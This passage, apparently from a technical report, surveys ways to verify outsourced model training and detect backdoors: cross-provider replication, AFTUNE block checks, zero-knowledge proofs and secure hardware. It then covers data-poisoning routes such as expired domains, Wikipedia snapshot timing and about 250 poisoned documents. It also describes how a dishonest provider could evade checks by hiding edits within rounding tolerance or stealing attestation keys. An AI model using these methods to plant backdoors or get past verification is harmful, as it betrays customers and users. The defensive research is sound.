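A customer can also check a run without the provider's log by comparing the work of several companies. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025), the customer chooses a main provider, which does the whole run and returns the weights after every k steps. For some of these k-step sub-runs, the customer also sends the starting weights, data and settings to the other providers and collects their results.

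Honest providers return slightly different models, because of rounding and random choices such as the order of the data, but the models behave alike. If a provider also trains in a backdoor, the model behaves differently, and the customer can notice this without knowing the trigger or even the type of backdoor.

The customer has to compare the models' behaviour rather than their weights. A malicious provider can keep a model's weights close to their starting values by training with a very low learning rate, and in the experiments a direct comparison of weights failed to detect this. Jia and colleagues therefore use a measure called Zest, which blanks out parts of some reference images, records how each model's answers change, and turns the pattern into a list of numbers that can be compared across models. The customer calculates the distance between every pair of models, finds the tightest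 cluster of distances and assumes that these come from honest pairs. A statistical test then determines whether enough of the main provider's distances fit in that cluster.

The main experiments had 16 providers, eight of them malicious, each with a different backdoor or trigger. Jia and colleagues report that over 15 runs with different datasets and settings, their method classified 239 of 240 providers (99.6%) correctly. It caught every malicious provider and wrongly flagged one honest one. The researchers had tuned some of the backdoors to work only slightly better than chance, which should have made them harder to find. However, the providers were separate machines in a laboratory, not real cloud companies.

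The method depends on some providers being honest, and on the malicious ones not working together or using the same backdoor. Half can be malicious when there are 16, but the number of honest providers matters more than the proportion. Jia and colleagues needed about six honest providers to keep accuracy above 95%, however many there were in total. Few customers have accounts with that many companies. With three providers, one of them malicious, they could still identify the malicious one by sending each provider the same job five times. If colluding providers return at least as many models as honest ones, though, the tightest cluster may be the malicious one.

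Repeating only some sub-runs also leaves gaps. If a provider can plant a backdoor in a single step, the chance that the customer repeats that step is

m × k / T

where m is the number of repeated sub-runs and T is the total number of steps. One of their examples divides a run into 45 sub-runs of 2,000 steps. Repeating five of these gives an 11% chance of detection. With two extra providers, that adds 20,000 steps to a run of 90,000, and with 15 it adds 150,000, which is more than the run itself. In practice the odds are somewhat better, because later honest training tends to erase a backdoor that the provider planted once and did not reinforce. The provider also doesn't know how many sub-runs are left, so it can't simply wait for the last one.

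The method can't be used with many current services, for two reasons. The customer needs the weights after every sub-run, which providers of closed models don't release, and Zest works only for models that sort inputs into categories. Jia and colleagues tested it successfully on a language model that classified news articles, but they know of no equivalent measure for models that generate text. Every extra provider also gets a copy of the customer's data, which makes the method less suitable for a customer who is also worried about theft.

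### AFTUNE

Jin and colleagues designed their system, AFTUNE, for customers who never receive the weights. The provider itself repeats the chosen parts of the run, inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) that it cannot interfere with.

1. Before there is any contract, the provider publishes a hash of the base model's weights. The customer computes hashes of its own training examples.
2. The provider trains the model on ordinary processors. The software treats the run as a grid, with the model's layers along one side and the training steps along the other, and divides it into blocks of, say, four layers by eight steps. At the edges of each block it saves the values that pass forward between layers, the gradients that pass back, and the weights and optimizer settings before and after.
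3. The provider hashes all of these and sends the hashes to the customer. It keeps the saved values in its own storage.
4. After the run, the customer picks some blocks at random and names them.
5. For each one, the TEE loads the saved values and checks them against the hashes. It then repeats the block's calculation, compares the results with the provider's, and tells the customer only whether the block passed.

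The division into layers is necessary because the TEE has limited memory. The TEE in the experiments had 16 gigabytes, but a model with 14 billion weights needs about 28 gigabytes to store them at two bytes each, and training requires additional memory.

The provider computed the hashes itself, and by themselves they show only that it has not changed the recorded values since. But each block's inputs are its neighbours' outputs, so a provider that records a false value has to record a false calculation in at least one block. The inputs at the edges of the grid are the base model, whose hash the provider published before it knew who the customer was, and the customer's own data.

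If nobody checks the false block, however, checking the others will not reveal it. Later blocks pass because the provider computes them correctly from the false block's result, and the final model keeps whatever the provider put there.

### How many blocks to check

Suppose the run has N blocks, the provider has altered b of them, and the customer checks n at random. The provider escapes if all n come from the unaltered blocks:

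chance of escape = C(N − b, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n blocks from N. With 1,000 blocks, of which 100 are altered and 10 are checked, this comes to

900/1000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991 ≈ 0.35

so the customer detects the alteration about 65% of the time. If the provider altered only one block, the same ten checks would detect it 1% of the time. The table gives the chance of detection for other combinations.

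| Altered blocks out of 1,000 | 10 checked | 100 checked | 500 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The number of altered blocks depends on what the provider is trying to do. Skipping training to save money affects a large part of the grid. For a run of 2,048 examples on Llama-3.1-8B, Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5% of the blocks would have a 99.3% chance of catching a provider that skipped half the steps, and an 87.3% chance if it skipped a quarter. Editing the weights can affect far fewer blocks. A provider that changes 10% of the weights at one step may need to alter only one block, and checking half of all the blocks then catches it half the time. Using two layers per block instead of four raises that to 75%, because the same edit covers more blocks.

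Random checks are therefore good at catching a provider that does less work than agreed, but bad at catching one that makes a single careful edit. Jin and colleagues reply that the provider can't know in advance which blocks the customer will check, and that being caught once would destroy its reputation. This should deter a large company with many customers. It is less likely to deter an employee acting alone, who has less to lose, or an outsider who has broken into the provider's systems.

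Poisoning lies between these cases, and the customer can do better than checking blocks at random. Poisoned examples enter the model at the first layers, so the customer need only check the input blocks, which contain those layers. Jin and colleagues consider a provider that replaces 10% of the training examples, in a run divided into blocks of four layers by eight steps. Checking 20% of all blocks at random catches the poisoning 35.9% of the time. Checking only input blocks, at a 10% rate, catches it 97.8% of the time.

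The second figure sounds less surprising once the 10% is clear. The run has 128 steps of 16 examples, which makes 16 input blocks, and the provider can pack its 205 poisoned examples into two of them. The published result fits only if the rate means 10% of *all* the blocks. That is about 14 checks, enough to cover roughly 85% of the input blocks:

- Random checks at 20%: 1 − 0.8² ≈ 36%
- Input blocks only, 85% covered: 1 − 0.15² ≈ 98%
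- Input blocks only, 10% covered: 1 − 0.9² = 19%

A customer would be badly wrong to treat the result as a guarantee about checking one input block in ten. But the calculation assumes that the provider can put the poisoned examples anywhere. If the customer fixes the order in advance and the poisoned examples are scattered through the run, nearly every input block will contain some, and one or two checks should be enough. These checks would also catch an employee who deletes the poisoned examples after the run, because the committed hashes would not match the customer's data.

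The customer has to keep its choice of blocks secret until the provider has sent all its hashes. If the customer starts checking during the run, the provider can see when the TEE is working and on which blocks, and may learn which parts of the grid the customer tends to leave unchecked. Jin and colleagues recommend waiting until training is over to start checking, whenever possible.

### What the record costs

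The cost depends mainly on the size of the blocks. For 2,048 examples on Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion weights, training without any record took 114.9 seconds. The figures with AFTUNE were:

| Block size | Training time | Added time | Storage | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers × 4 steps | 146.6 s | 28% | 303.8 GB | 29.8 s |
| 4 layers × 8 steps | 134.9 s | 17% | 206.4 GB | 77.5 s |
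| 4 layers × 16 steps | 128.1 s | 11% | 178.9 GB | 122.1 s |

Larger blocks have fewer edges to hash and store, but each takes longer to check, and an edit can be confined to fewer of them. These runs used a simple optimizer because AdamW, which is more common, stores two extra values for every weight and did not fit in the processors' memory. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, switching to AdamW raised the added time from 21% to 33% and storage from 146 to 207 gigabytes, so customers should expect more added time and storage than the table shows.

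Storage could be the larger obstacle. At the middle block size, the record takes up about 100 megabytes per example per epoch. If its size grew in proportion, a job with 100,000 examples and three epochs would need around 30 terabytes. Someone has to keep the whole record until the customer finishes checking.

Checking every block would give certainty rather than a probability, but it is slow. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, which makes at least 160 blocks at the middle block size. Checking them one after another would take nearly three and a half hours, for a training run of just over two minutes. The checks are independent, so a provider with many TEEs could run them in parallel. They also run on ordinary processors, so they don't delay the more expensive ones used for training.

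The same method can check the answers a provider gives once the model is in use. Each request counts as a single step, and the provider records only the forward pass. On Qwen3-14B, this added 7% to 15% to the response time and one to three megabytes of storage per request. A check took 17 to 27 seconds.

### Rounding errors

All these schemes except exact replication have to accept small differences, because computers store numbers with a fixed number of digits and round the rest. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Different processors split up long sums in different ways, so two machines that both follow the training procedure correctly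 soon have slightly different weights, and those differences carry into each later step.

A provider might try to pass off small malicious changes as rounding error. Jin and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a model's weights that would plant a backdoor. They made the attacker's task as easy as possible by requiring the backdoor to work on only one input, but the change was still orders of magnitude larger than the differences between honest machines. They also tested two published methods for editing a backdoor into a language model, and both produced large deviations in the altered blocks.

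These results concern a single change. In a long run, a provider could instead change the weights slightly in every block, staying within the tolerance each time, so that the changes add up. The wide gap that Jin and colleagues measured makes this difficult in a run with 16 rows of blocks, but gives less assurance for a run with thousands. Caution is warranted because forgers defeated proof-of-learning by exploiting its tolerance at many steps in succession.

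The tolerance is already a problem when checking answers to users' requests. Many models run in bfloat16, a compact 16-bit number format. At that precision, the change needed to alter an answer was often about as small as the rounding error, so any threshold that caught such changes would also have flagged honest providers. With 32-bit numbers, the rounding errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller and easy to tell apart from these changes. Jin and colleagues therefore treat 32-bit precision as the minimum for checking answers. They add that a provider would rarely have time to work out such a subtle change while a user was waiting, but they don't treat this as a guarantee.

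### Exact repetition and disputes

Another approach is to remove the differences between machines, so that honest training runs give identical results and a verifier can compare their hashes. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the trainer calculates at a higher precision than it needs and rounds the result of each intermediate calculation. This removes most discrepancies, since two numbers that differ only in their last digits usually round to the same value. When a number is so close to a rounding boundary that two machines might round it in opposite directions, the trainer records which way it rounded and the auditor rounds the same way. The method exactly reproduced the training of an image classifier and of GPT-2 on three types of Nvidia processor, though both models are small by current standards.

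*Verde* (Arun et al., 2025) instead uses a software library that makes different processors do the additions in the same order, so they round in the same places.

If honest runs agree exactly, a referee can settle a dispute between two parties about a long run without repeating all of it. Each party does the whole run and commits to a hash of the weights at every step. The referee compares the two hashes at the halfway point. If they match, the runs diverged later; otherwise, they diverged earlier. The referee keeps halving the remaining stretch until it finds the first step where the hashes differ. For a run of 78,000 steps, this takes at most 17 comparisons, after which the referee repeats that one step to see who is right. *Verde* narrows the dispute further, to a single operation within the step. The method would not work if honest runs matched only within a tolerance, because their hashes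 would differ almost from the start.

The guarantee is much stronger than that of random checks. The customer gets the correct result if just one of the parties it hired is honest, whereas the method that compares providers' models needed about six. A change to a single step is also as easy to find as a change to thousands. But at least two parties have to do all the training. A customer can reduce the bill by having an auditor repeat only some of its jobs, but then cheating may go undetected, as with random checks.

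### Harmful instructions, faithfully followed

Repeating a calculation shows whether the provider followed the agreed procedure, but not whether that procedure was safe. If a third party has planted poisoned pages in the web text that the customer collected, the customer's hashes will cover those pages too, and an honest provider will train on them and pass every check. If several providers repeat the work, their models will all learn the same backdoor, so comparing the models will not reveal it.

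A verifier will also reproduce the backdoor if it repeats the run with the same tampered code, such as the altered loss code of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov. A verifier with an independently written program would be more likely to notice the tampering, but the two programs would also be more likely to differ in harmless ways, so the verifier would need a looser tolerance.

The base model poses a similar difficulty. AFTUNE requires the provider to publish the base model's hash before it has a contract with the customer, so the provider cannot prepare a special version for that customer. But a backdoor aimed at all users would already be in the weights when the provider computed the hash. Proof-of-learning would require a proof for the base model's training, but that proof would not show whether the original data was clean.

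## Proving a training run with cryptography or secure hardware

Random checks can easily miss a single altered block. Two other methods are meant to cover the whole run. In the first, the provider trains on its ordinary machines and supplies a zero-knowledge proof that it carried out the agreed calculation. The proof reveals nothing else about the secret inputs. In the second, the provider runs the job inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the hardware signs a statement identifying the program it loaded.

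### What the provider proves at each step

The provider first commits to the training data and the starting weights. These commitments fix the contents, as ordinary hashes do, but their mathematical form also lets the provider prove facts about the contents without disclosing them. After each training step, the provider commits to the new weights too. For step t, it then proves that it knows a batch of examples B_t and weights W_t and W_(t+1) that match the commitments and satisfy

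W_(t+1) = W_t − η × g(W_t, B_t)

where η is the step size and g is the gradient of the agreed loss. (This is the simplest training rule. Others have more terms, but the proof has the same structure.)

Several of the attacks by a dishonest trainer would make this statement false. Extra poisoned examples would not match the data commitment, and altered loss code would produce a different gradient. Weights edited by hand after training would no longer match the last commitment. But a harmful ordering of genuine examples would still pass unless the statement also fixes how the provider picks each batch. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds such a rule. The verifier can either replay the selection or check it without learning which examples the provider used.

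To make a proof, the provider rewrites the step as arithmetic on whole numbers modulo a large prime. Most of the work is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion individual multiplications, but a method called sumcheck lets a verifier check all of them in 36 short rounds. In each round, the provider sends a polynomial that summarises part of the sum, the verifier picks a random number, and the provider has to justify the polynomial's value at that number in the next round. A wrong polynomial of degree d can agree with the right one at no more than d points, so a random number will almost certainly expose it. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, put the chance of accepting a false sum at no more than

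m × d / |F|

where m is the number of rounds, d is the highest degree and |F| is the number of values available, about 2^254 in their system. For 36 rounds and degree 2, this is less than one in 10^74.

Some operations, such as exponentials, are awkward to express as sums and products. For these, the provider proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table of correct pairs.

Whole-number arithmetic is exact, so the verifier does not need the tolerance for rounding errors that forgers exploited in proof-of-learning. But AI processors normally use floating-point numbers, and Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, object that existing proofs therefore verify a different calculation from the one the hardware ran. They consider this acceptable for checking a model's answers but not for checking its training.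 The customer must therefore receive the weights from the whole-number calculation, because the proof does not cover weights from a similar floating-point run.

### Kaizen and the cost of full training

A run with thousands of steps would leave the customer with thousands of proofs to check. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that avoids this by making each proof cover the one before it. The proof for step 2 shows that the provider calculated step 2 correctly and had a valid proof for step 1. Each later proof does the same for its own step and the proof before it, so the customer only has to check the last one. The provider doesn't have to decide in advance how many steps there will be.

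Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested Kaizen on a version of VGG-11, an image classifier, with 10 million weights, using batches of 16 images. The final proof was 1.63 megabytes and took 130 milliseconds to check, regardless of the length of the run or the size of the dataset. Producing the proof took 15 minutes per training step. At that rate, the 3,125 steps needed for one pass through 50,000 images would take more than a month.

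Other systems have been faster on different networks. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per step for an eight-layer network, also with 10 million weights, and a more recent system needed 70 seconds per step for a recurrent network with 12 million. The networks differ too much for a direct comparison, but all three are roughly a thousand times smaller than the language models that customers now fine-tune. Proofs of training may become practical sooner for simpler models. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) presents the first proof of training for XGBoost, a method based on decision trees that works well on tables of data.

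### Why larger proofs cover only adapters

The largest models in published proofs of training have 13 billion weights, and the provider trains only a small adapter for these models. Liao and colleagues' system, also known as VeriLoRA, proves all three parts of a step of low-rank adaptation: running the model on an example, calculating the gradients and updating the adapter.

Keeping the original weights frozen saves a lot of work because the provider can commit to them once and reuse the commitment at every step. Full training would change billions of weights each time and require a new commitment to all of them. Even with frozen weights, the proof must cover each example's forward pass through every layer and the calculation of gradients back through the model.

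Liao and colleagues tested six models with between 3 billion and 13 billion weights, using one training example per step. Proving a step took 122 to 249 seconds on a single Nvidia A100 processor, and making the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. For the slowest model, 1,000 steps would take almost three days to prove, or more than nine days if the provider had to redo all the commitments at every step. Their system produces a separate set of proofs for each step, while *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* folds its step proofs together, much as Kaizen does.

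Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, reran VeriLoRA to measure how long each part takes. Taotao Wang co-wrote both papers, so this was not an independent replication. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving facts about the frozen weights took about 12 seconds whether the example was 64 or 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) long. Proving facts about the intermediate values took 7 seconds at the shorter length and 68 seconds at the longer one. At the longer length, the whole step took 327 seconds and needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte processor has.

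The two papers also differ on how long the proofs take to check. Liao and colleagues report less than four seconds for every model. Xia and colleagues found that checking took between 14% and 31% of the proving time, which would be at least 46 seconds for the 327-second step. A customer would still do much less work than the provider, but checking thousands of steps separately would take a long time.

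Xia and colleagues estimate that proving an adapter step takes about 1,000 times as long as training it. The customer could therefore have hundreds of other companies repeat the job for the same amount of computing. A proof is worthwhile only if repeating the job is impossible or unacceptable, for example because the provider won't show anyone else its weights, or because many people who don't trust one another need to check the result.

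### Proving less than the whole calculation

A customer may care more about what was in the training data than about whether each multiplication was done correctly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes ZkAudit, which works in two stages. First, the provider commits to its dataset and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that data. Later, an auditor can choose a calculation to run on the committed data or weights, and the provider returns the answer with a proof that it is correct.

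This could help detect poisoning. An auditor who suspected that the meaningless word "cf" was a trigger could ask how many training examples contained it and how many of those had a particular label. The provider would not have to reveal the examples and could not leave any out of the count. But the auditor has to know which trigger to ask about.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prove the finished model's test score rather than its training, because they consider it impractical to prove every gradient calculation for a large language model. The provider commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses test inputs, and the provider proves the model's score on them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the parts of the calculation that the researchers measured took 131 seconds to prove, and this time does not depend on how long the training lasted.

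The order of events prevents the provider from tuning the model to the test or substituting a better model. But a backdoored model can pass this test as easily as it can pass the customer's own acceptance test, and the proof will then confirm its score.

### A proposal for the largest training runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think proofs could cover the initial training of the largest models if the provider proved only selected parts. They cite an estimate that existing methods would make such training about 500,000 times more expensive. In their design, the provider commits to intermediate results during training, while a device the auditor controls records hashes of the traffic between machines. The auditor then picks steps at random, and the provider must prove that the agreed procedure produced the recorded values.

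They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, mostly because the processors would have to produce exactly repeatable results. That figure excludes the cost of making the proofs. They expect a working demonstration to take about three years and list 13 unsolved research problems. Because the auditor checks a sample, the customer would get a probability of detection, as with AFTUNE, instead of a proof of every step.

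### How a customer checks secure hardware

A TEE avoids most of this extra calculation because the program runs normally and the hardware signs a statement identifying it. In principle, a customer could use one for a whole training job as follows.

1. The customer and provider agree on a training program. When the provider starts it in the TEE, the hardware computes a hash of the code and initial settings. This hash is called the measurement.
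2. The customer sends a new random number. The hardware puts it in a report with the measurement and a public key created inside the TEE, then signs the report with a key that can be traced to the chip's maker.
3. The customer checks the signature and the random number, which prevents the provider from reusing an old report. It also compares the measurement with the hash of the agreed program. If everything matches, the customer encrypts the key to its data so that only the TEE can read it, and sends it.
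4. The program decrypts the data, trains the model and seals the weights by encrypting them for the customer. If the provider wants to keep the weights secret, the program can instead seal them for another approved TEE that will answer the customer's requests. It signs a record containing hashes of the data, the starting model, the settings and the finished weights.

The last record matters because the measurement may cover only the program the hardware loaded at the start. If that program later reads a settings file or downloads a base model, the customer also needs a hash of that file or model.

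A matching hardware measurement does not show that the program is safe, because tampered code will also match if the customer approved its hash. When the provider treats its training code as a trade secret, the customer can't inspect it and has to rely on an outside auditor to approve the program's hash.

### Large models and protected processors

Training usually runs on graphics processors (GPUs) or similar accelerators, so a TEE on the main processor is not enough. The accelerator must also protect its own memory and prove its identity before the main processor sends it any data. Jin and colleagues say that TEEs on main processors are widely available, including from Google and Amazon, but that GPU TEEs are still emerging and support on accelerators remains inconsistent.

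Memory limits what a single protected processor can train. Suppose a model with 13 billion weights needs two bytes for each weight, two for its gradient and eight for the AdamW optimizer. The total is 156 gigabytes before counting intermediate values, about twice the memory of an 80-gigabyte processor. If the customer trains only an adapter, the frozen weights take up 26 gigabytes and the adapter adds little. Adapters therefore make secure hardware easier to use. They also make proofs easier to produce, but for a different reason.

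A larger job must be split across several processors, which exchange gradients and other values at every step. Outside the protected chips, that traffic must be encrypted and checked for tampering. The overhead of confidential training therefore depends heavily on how many processors take part and how they are connected, so a low overhead measured on one processor answering requests would be a poor predictor of the overhead of training on eight. Jin and colleagues judged it impractical to train a large model entirely inside TEEs.

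### Attacks on the hardware

The operator of a TEE owns the machine and can watch it from outside or even open it, and published attacks have exploited both kinds of access. CipherSteal, a 2025 attack cited in *OVIG* (2026), steals input data from neural networks in TEEs through a ciphertext side channel. In some TEE designs, encrypting the same value twice at the same memory address produces the same ciphertext. An observer who can't decrypt the memory can still see when a value repeats and gradually infer what the program is processing.

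Physical attacks can do more damage. In TEE.fail, published in October 2025, US researchers placed a device between the processor and its memory in servers with Intel and AMD chips. They recorded the encrypted traffic and used it to recover secret keys, including keys used for attestation. Intel and AMD replied that their designs are not meant to stop attacks that require physical access.

That reply does little to reassure a customer who suspects the provider that owns the building. If the provider steals an attestation key, it can sign a false report that the approved program is running in a TEE while it runs something else on an unprotected machine. The customer will then release its data to the provider and accept whatever weights come back. The theft also casts doubt on older reports signed with the same key. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this weakness because it does not depend on any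 secret key held by the provider's hardware.

The risk depends on the operator. A large cloud company can restrict who enters its data centres and has a reputation to protect. A small company renting out processors from an unknown location offers less assurance. Allen and colleagues likewise consider TEEs suitable only where the customer can make some assumptions about the operator.

### Choosing between the two

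| | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About 1,000 times the training time for an adapter step, according to Xia and colleagues | Much lower, but encrypting traffic between processors adds to it |
| Scale | Adapters for models with up to 13 billion weights; full training only for far smaller models | Limited by protected memory and by which accelerators support it |
| What stays secret from the provider | Nothing it needs for training, including the customer's data | The data and, if sealed for the customer, the weights |
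| What stays secret from the customer or auditor | The provider's weights and any private training data | Whatever the approved program does not release |
| What the customer must trust | The cryptography, the proof software and the wording of the statement | The chip maker, its keys and firmware, and people with physical access |

A zero-knowledge proof hides information from the person checking it, but the provider still has to read the data to train on it and make the proof. The name can therefore mislead a customer who is worried about data theft. A customer with confidential medical records would need secure hardware or its own machines, even if the provider could prove every step.

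For most customers who want to protect a large fine-tuning job, secure hardware is the more realistic choice today. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object to using it for international agreements because a few companies own the chip designs and a government may not want to depend on a foreign supplier. They estimate that purpose-built verification hardware would take six to ten years to develop and install. A business that already runs its software on those companies' chips has less reason to worry about depending on them.

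If the customer receives only an endpoint, the provider has to prove its answers separately or run the model in a TEE. One system that Xia and colleagues review took more than 13 minutes to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. They also list a company's claim to prove 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights, but it comes from the company's blog and has not been peer-reviewed.

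### Clean inputs

Neither a proof nor an attestation shows that the training data or the pretrained model was clean, and repeating parts of a run doesn't show this either. Allen and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a program that fetches a weather report. Secure hardware can show that the report came from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate.

Secrecy can make poisoning harder to find. Allen and colleagues give the example of four hospitals that want to train a diagnostic model on their combined patient records. Training in a TEE that hides each hospital's records from the others improves patients' privacy, but it also lets a hospital contribute poisoned records without its partners seeing them. The hospitals would have to agree on checks for the program to run on the records before training, and those checks would find only the kinds of poisoning that someone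 had thought to look for.

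## How poisoned data reaches an honest trainer

A provider can follow every instruction and still deliver a backdoored model if an outsider has poisoned the training data. The outsider has less power than a dishonest trainer, because they usually don't know the model's design or training settings and may get only one attempt. But they don't need access to the provider's systems, and publishing some web pages or taking a job labelling data may be enough.

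### Web pages that change after someone lists them

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and anyone who wants the images has to download them from those addresses. Maintainers publish lists because the images themselves would take up too much storage or raise privacy and copyright problems. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that whoever controls an address can replace the image after the maintainer has listed it. Two people who use the same list can therefore end up with different data.

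An attacker can gain control of images in a dataset without breaking into a website, by buying the domain names that host them after the owners stop paying. For LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, Carlini and colleagues found that control of 0.01% of the images (about 40,000) would have cost at most $60 a year. New datasets had the same problem. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and by the day of its release, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images.

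To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They answered every request with an error message, so they poisoned nothing, but they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads over six months.

They also tested whether so few images would affect a model. They replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image model on the result. They couldn't change the captions, so they picked images whose captions already suited the attack. In 60% of cases, the model misclassified one chosen picture in the way they wanted. Attacks meant to make a safety filter block a harmless picture worked more than 90% of the time. Each attack targets a single picture and has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor in the usual sense.

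Language-model developers train on snapshots of Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when the software copied it. In 2022 the software copied articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who timed edits well could have got malicious text into 6.5% of English articles and a median of 8.2% across the other languages they studied. They made no edits themselves, and they expected bans and limits on how fast one person can edit to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

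### Labels, ratings, generated text and customers' files

Fine-tuning datasets are smaller and usually more carefully chosen than web data, but many people still contribute to them. Developers buy examples from contractors, and an attacker could become one, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Researchers have studied this route less than poisoning through the web. When several workers label the same photograph, the honest ones can outvote an attacker, but nobody can outvote an attacker who writes complete examples alone. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which 100 poisoned instructions taught a language model to treat chosen phrases as negative.

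Poisoned data can also enter through human preference ratings. Workers compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model is trained to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If a worker consistently prefers harmful answers when a trigger is present, the reward model can learn to score such answers highly when the trigger appears, and the language model then learns to produce them. Rando and Tramèr demonstrated a backdoor of this kind in 2023, and a 2024 benchmark, PoisonBench, found such attacks feasible against several methods of learning from preferences. The developer may find them hard to spot because people honestly disagree about which answer is better, so an unusual rating is only weak evidence of an attack.

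In distillation, where a small model trains on a larger model's answers, a backdoor in the larger model affects only the answers to prompts that contain its trigger. Ordinary prompts rarely contain the trigger, so this kind of backdoor may not spread by accident. But a supplier that wants to poison the answers doesn't need a trigger in the prompts, because it can put poisoned text directly into the data it sends.

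The customer's own files often contain text by strangers too. A company that fine-tunes a model on support tickets trains it on text that anyone with an account could have submitted. If the company's staff wrote the replies, the attacker controls only half of each example, but the LAION attack shows that this can be enough when the other half already suits the attacker. Customers can also submit data that weakens the safeguards a provider has built into its model.

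### The number of documents an attacker needs

Researchers studying poisoned pretraining data used to assume that the attacker controlled a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. This made large models look safer, because they train on more data, so the attacker would have to supply more text. Souly and colleagues tested the assumption in a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

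Researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found used computing power efficiently. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

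The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues detected this by measuring perplexity, which is how unpredictable the tokens in the output are. A random choice among 50 equally likely tokens has a perplexity of 50. They ran each model on 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

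The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size tested, and the trigger then raised perplexity by more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter model was no better protected than the smallest one, even though it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares this with what an attacker would need under the old assumption. The last row is hypothetical, since the experiments used at most 260 billion tokens.

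| Training text | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-weight model) | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-weight model) | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 15 trillion tokens (illustration) | 0.0000028% | about 8.9 million |

Under the old assumption, an attacker needs more poisoned documents as the dataset grows. If the number is fixed, the attacker needs no more documents to poison a large model than a small one, and a developer that collects more web pages gives the attacker more places to put them. One person can easily write 250 documents. Getting a developer to include them is harder, and Anthropic argues in its own account of the study that this was always the main obstacle. It points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

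### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed them. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and found that success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They fitted a formula to the results, in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

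attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

According to this formula, an attacker who wants an 80% success rate needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit the data about as well, so the exact numbers matter less than how little they grow with the size of the dataset.

The researchers repeated the test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using a backdoor that switched the answer from English to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. A contractor who wrote 1% of a 25,000-example dataset would contribute 250 examples, well over 90. In a dataset of 1,000, raising the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, cut the number needed from 90 to 20. The customer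 or provider chooses that setting, so an outside attacker has to guess it or submit more examples than necessary.

Souly and colleagues caution that their backdoors were simple, that more complicated behaviour may require more data, and that nobody knows whether the pattern continues in models much larger than 13 billion weights. They also did not establish whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a small test, the German backdoor almost disappeared after they trained a model containing it to answer German questions in English. But that training directly opposed the hidden behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose training that opposes it.

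### What later experiments found

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested more realistically whether a backdoor survives later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker chose.

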